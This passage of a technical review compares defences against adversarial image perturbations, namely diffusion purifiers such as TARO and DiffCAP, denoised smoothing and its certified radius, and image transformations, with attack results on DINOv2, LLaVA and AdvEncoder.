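| TARO-AA | 86.9% | 87.5% |

TARO lost 17 points under the stricter attack, and its 23-point lead over Score-Opt disappeared. The stricter test used only 128 images, so each figure could be off by several points, but that error is too small to explain the whole drop. The paper's headline result for plain TARO therefore has a milder form of the weakness that the paper reports in CLIPure.

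TARO-AA remained robust to AutoAttack and kept 90.1% accuracy under DiffBreak, though the DiffBreak test used only 64 images in each of three trials. Purification's main advantage over adversarial training is that the defender needn't know the attack in advance. TARO-AA loses some of that advantage because it depends on a network trained on generated attacks.

Both TARO versions are also slow. Five steps on 128 CIFAR-10 images took about 1.4 seconds. The main tests used 20 steps and averaged 20 runs per image, which would take almost a second per 32×32-pixel image.

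### Purifying images for a language model

DiffCAP, Fu and colleagues' purifier, adjusts the amount of noise to each image. It adds noise in small steps until the cosine similarity between the encoder's features before and after a step reaches 0.96, then denoises the image. Purification took about 1.1 seconds per image, half as long as with DiffPure.

Under attack at 4/255, DiffCAP raised LLaVA's caption score from 3.1 to 116.9, slightly above the undefended system's score on clean images. A hardened FARE encoder reached only 40.9 in the same comparison. But the attacker knew nothing about DiffCAP, whereas the attacker against FARE had the hardened encoder's weights, so the gap is weak evidence of which defence is stronger.

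DiffCAP also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in clean images from 37.1% to 28.3%, probably because the denoiser distorts small letters.

Fu and colleagues also ran an adaptive test at 8/255. With DiffCAP, LLaVA's caption score was 122.2 on clean images and 114.9 under BPDA with averaging. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet attacked DiffCAP with the full gradient, and DiffPure also looked strong under BPDA before better gradients reduced its accuracy to 47%.

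### When would a backbone-only attacker know the purifier?

An adopter who downloads a backbone is likely to download a purifier too, so an attacker who starts with only the backbone may still be able to run these adaptive attacks. Belousov and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both used published diffusion models, and anyone can reproduce JPEG compression, blur or dithering from a short description.

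If an attacker knows or guesses which purifier the adopter uses, they can put a copy of it in front of the public backbone and search for changes to the input that still disturb the features after purification. If the adopter keeps the backbone frozen, the attacker lacks only the head and the random noise that the adopter's purifier will draw. In attacks on DINOv2, knowing the head helped very little. If a developer released a backbone with a recommended purifier, the attacker would not even need to guess.

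An adopter can make this harder by training a private purifier or by keeping their choice of purifier secret. Secrecy gives limited protection because an attacker can average gradients over several likely purifiers. SIA already averages gradients over simple image changes, and it defeated low-noise denoising without using a denoiser.

None of these studies tested a full-gradient attack through a diffusion purifier and a public backbone against an unknown head. The informed attacks on DINOv2 retrieval come closest because they targeted features. However, they covered only part of the dithering defence and used a single noise sample for the denoiser.

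### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing combines purification with randomised smoothing to give a defence with a guarantee. The adopter denoises many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that an existing diffusion model can do the denoising, so the classifier needs no retraining.

Let p₁ be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p₂ an upper limit for every other class. An attacker who shifts the image by a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the two probabilities become

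Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖δ‖/σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The vote can't change while the first probability is larger than the second, which is true whenever

‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Fu and colleagues' theorem about adding noise to attacked images leads to the same condition. The guarantee holds no matter how much the attacker knows, even if they have the purifier, the backbone and the head.

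The radius is small for large images. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, it is about 1.16. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 3/255 gives a perturbation of length 4.6. Covering that perturbation with the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2, twice the full range of brightness, which would leave the denoiser very little of the picture to work with.

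The adopter also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, and Qu and colleagues consider 10,000 copies typical. Fu and colleagues measured about 6 milliseconds for one pass through their encoder, so encoding the copies one at a time would take about a minute, plus the time to denoise each one. Processing them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so it doesn't cover purifiers that run only once, as in the DINOv2 tests and DiffCAP. A majority vote also makes sense only for tasks with a fixed set of answers. Depth estimation or captioning would need another way to combine the outputs, with its own proof.

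### Why other tests found that transformations fail

Zhou and colleagues found that none of nineteen image transformations stopped attacks made on a public backbone. Most of the simple transformations tested by Belousov and colleagues also failed under SIA. Classification accuracy was 2.8% with JPEG compression, 1.2% with a horizontal flip and 3.9% with rotation. The best purifiers in Belousov and colleagues' tests were high-noise diffusion, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test, and dithering combined with blur, which restored most of DINOv2's accuracy.

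Zhou and colleagues' tests overlap with the DINOv2 tests mainly on blur. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, blur worked better than any other transformation against Ban and Dong's perturbation, which fits the DINOv2 results. AdvEncoder still changed more than 40% of predictions after blurring, while blur on DINOv2 left about 30% of attacked images misclassified. These figures are fairly close, although they measure different things.

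The perturbation budget probably explains much of the remaining difference. Zhou and colleagues used budgets of 8/255 to 10/255, up to 3.3 times as large as the 3/255 used in the DINOv2 tests. A blur that cut a perturbation to a third of its strength would leave a 10/255 attack about as strong as a 3/255 attack with no blur.

Image size may matter too. AdvEncoder's original tests used images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the DINOv2 images were apparently 224 by 224. A blur that spreads each pixel over several neighbours removes fine texture from a large image but can erase the markings on a traffic sign in a small one, so an adopter with small images can blur less before losing the subject. The backbones also differed, and the small ResNet-18 may cope less well with processed images than DINOv2, whose larger versions tolerated dithering better.

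Zhou and colleagues used universal perturbations, which can't depend on the exact pixels of any one image, and this may help them survive processing. PGD and SIA instead fit each perturbation to a single image, and only SIA prepares the perturbation to survive processing. Nobody has tested dithering with blur against AdvEncoder at 10/255, so the DINOv2 results don't show that this combination would stop the attack that defeated the other transformations.
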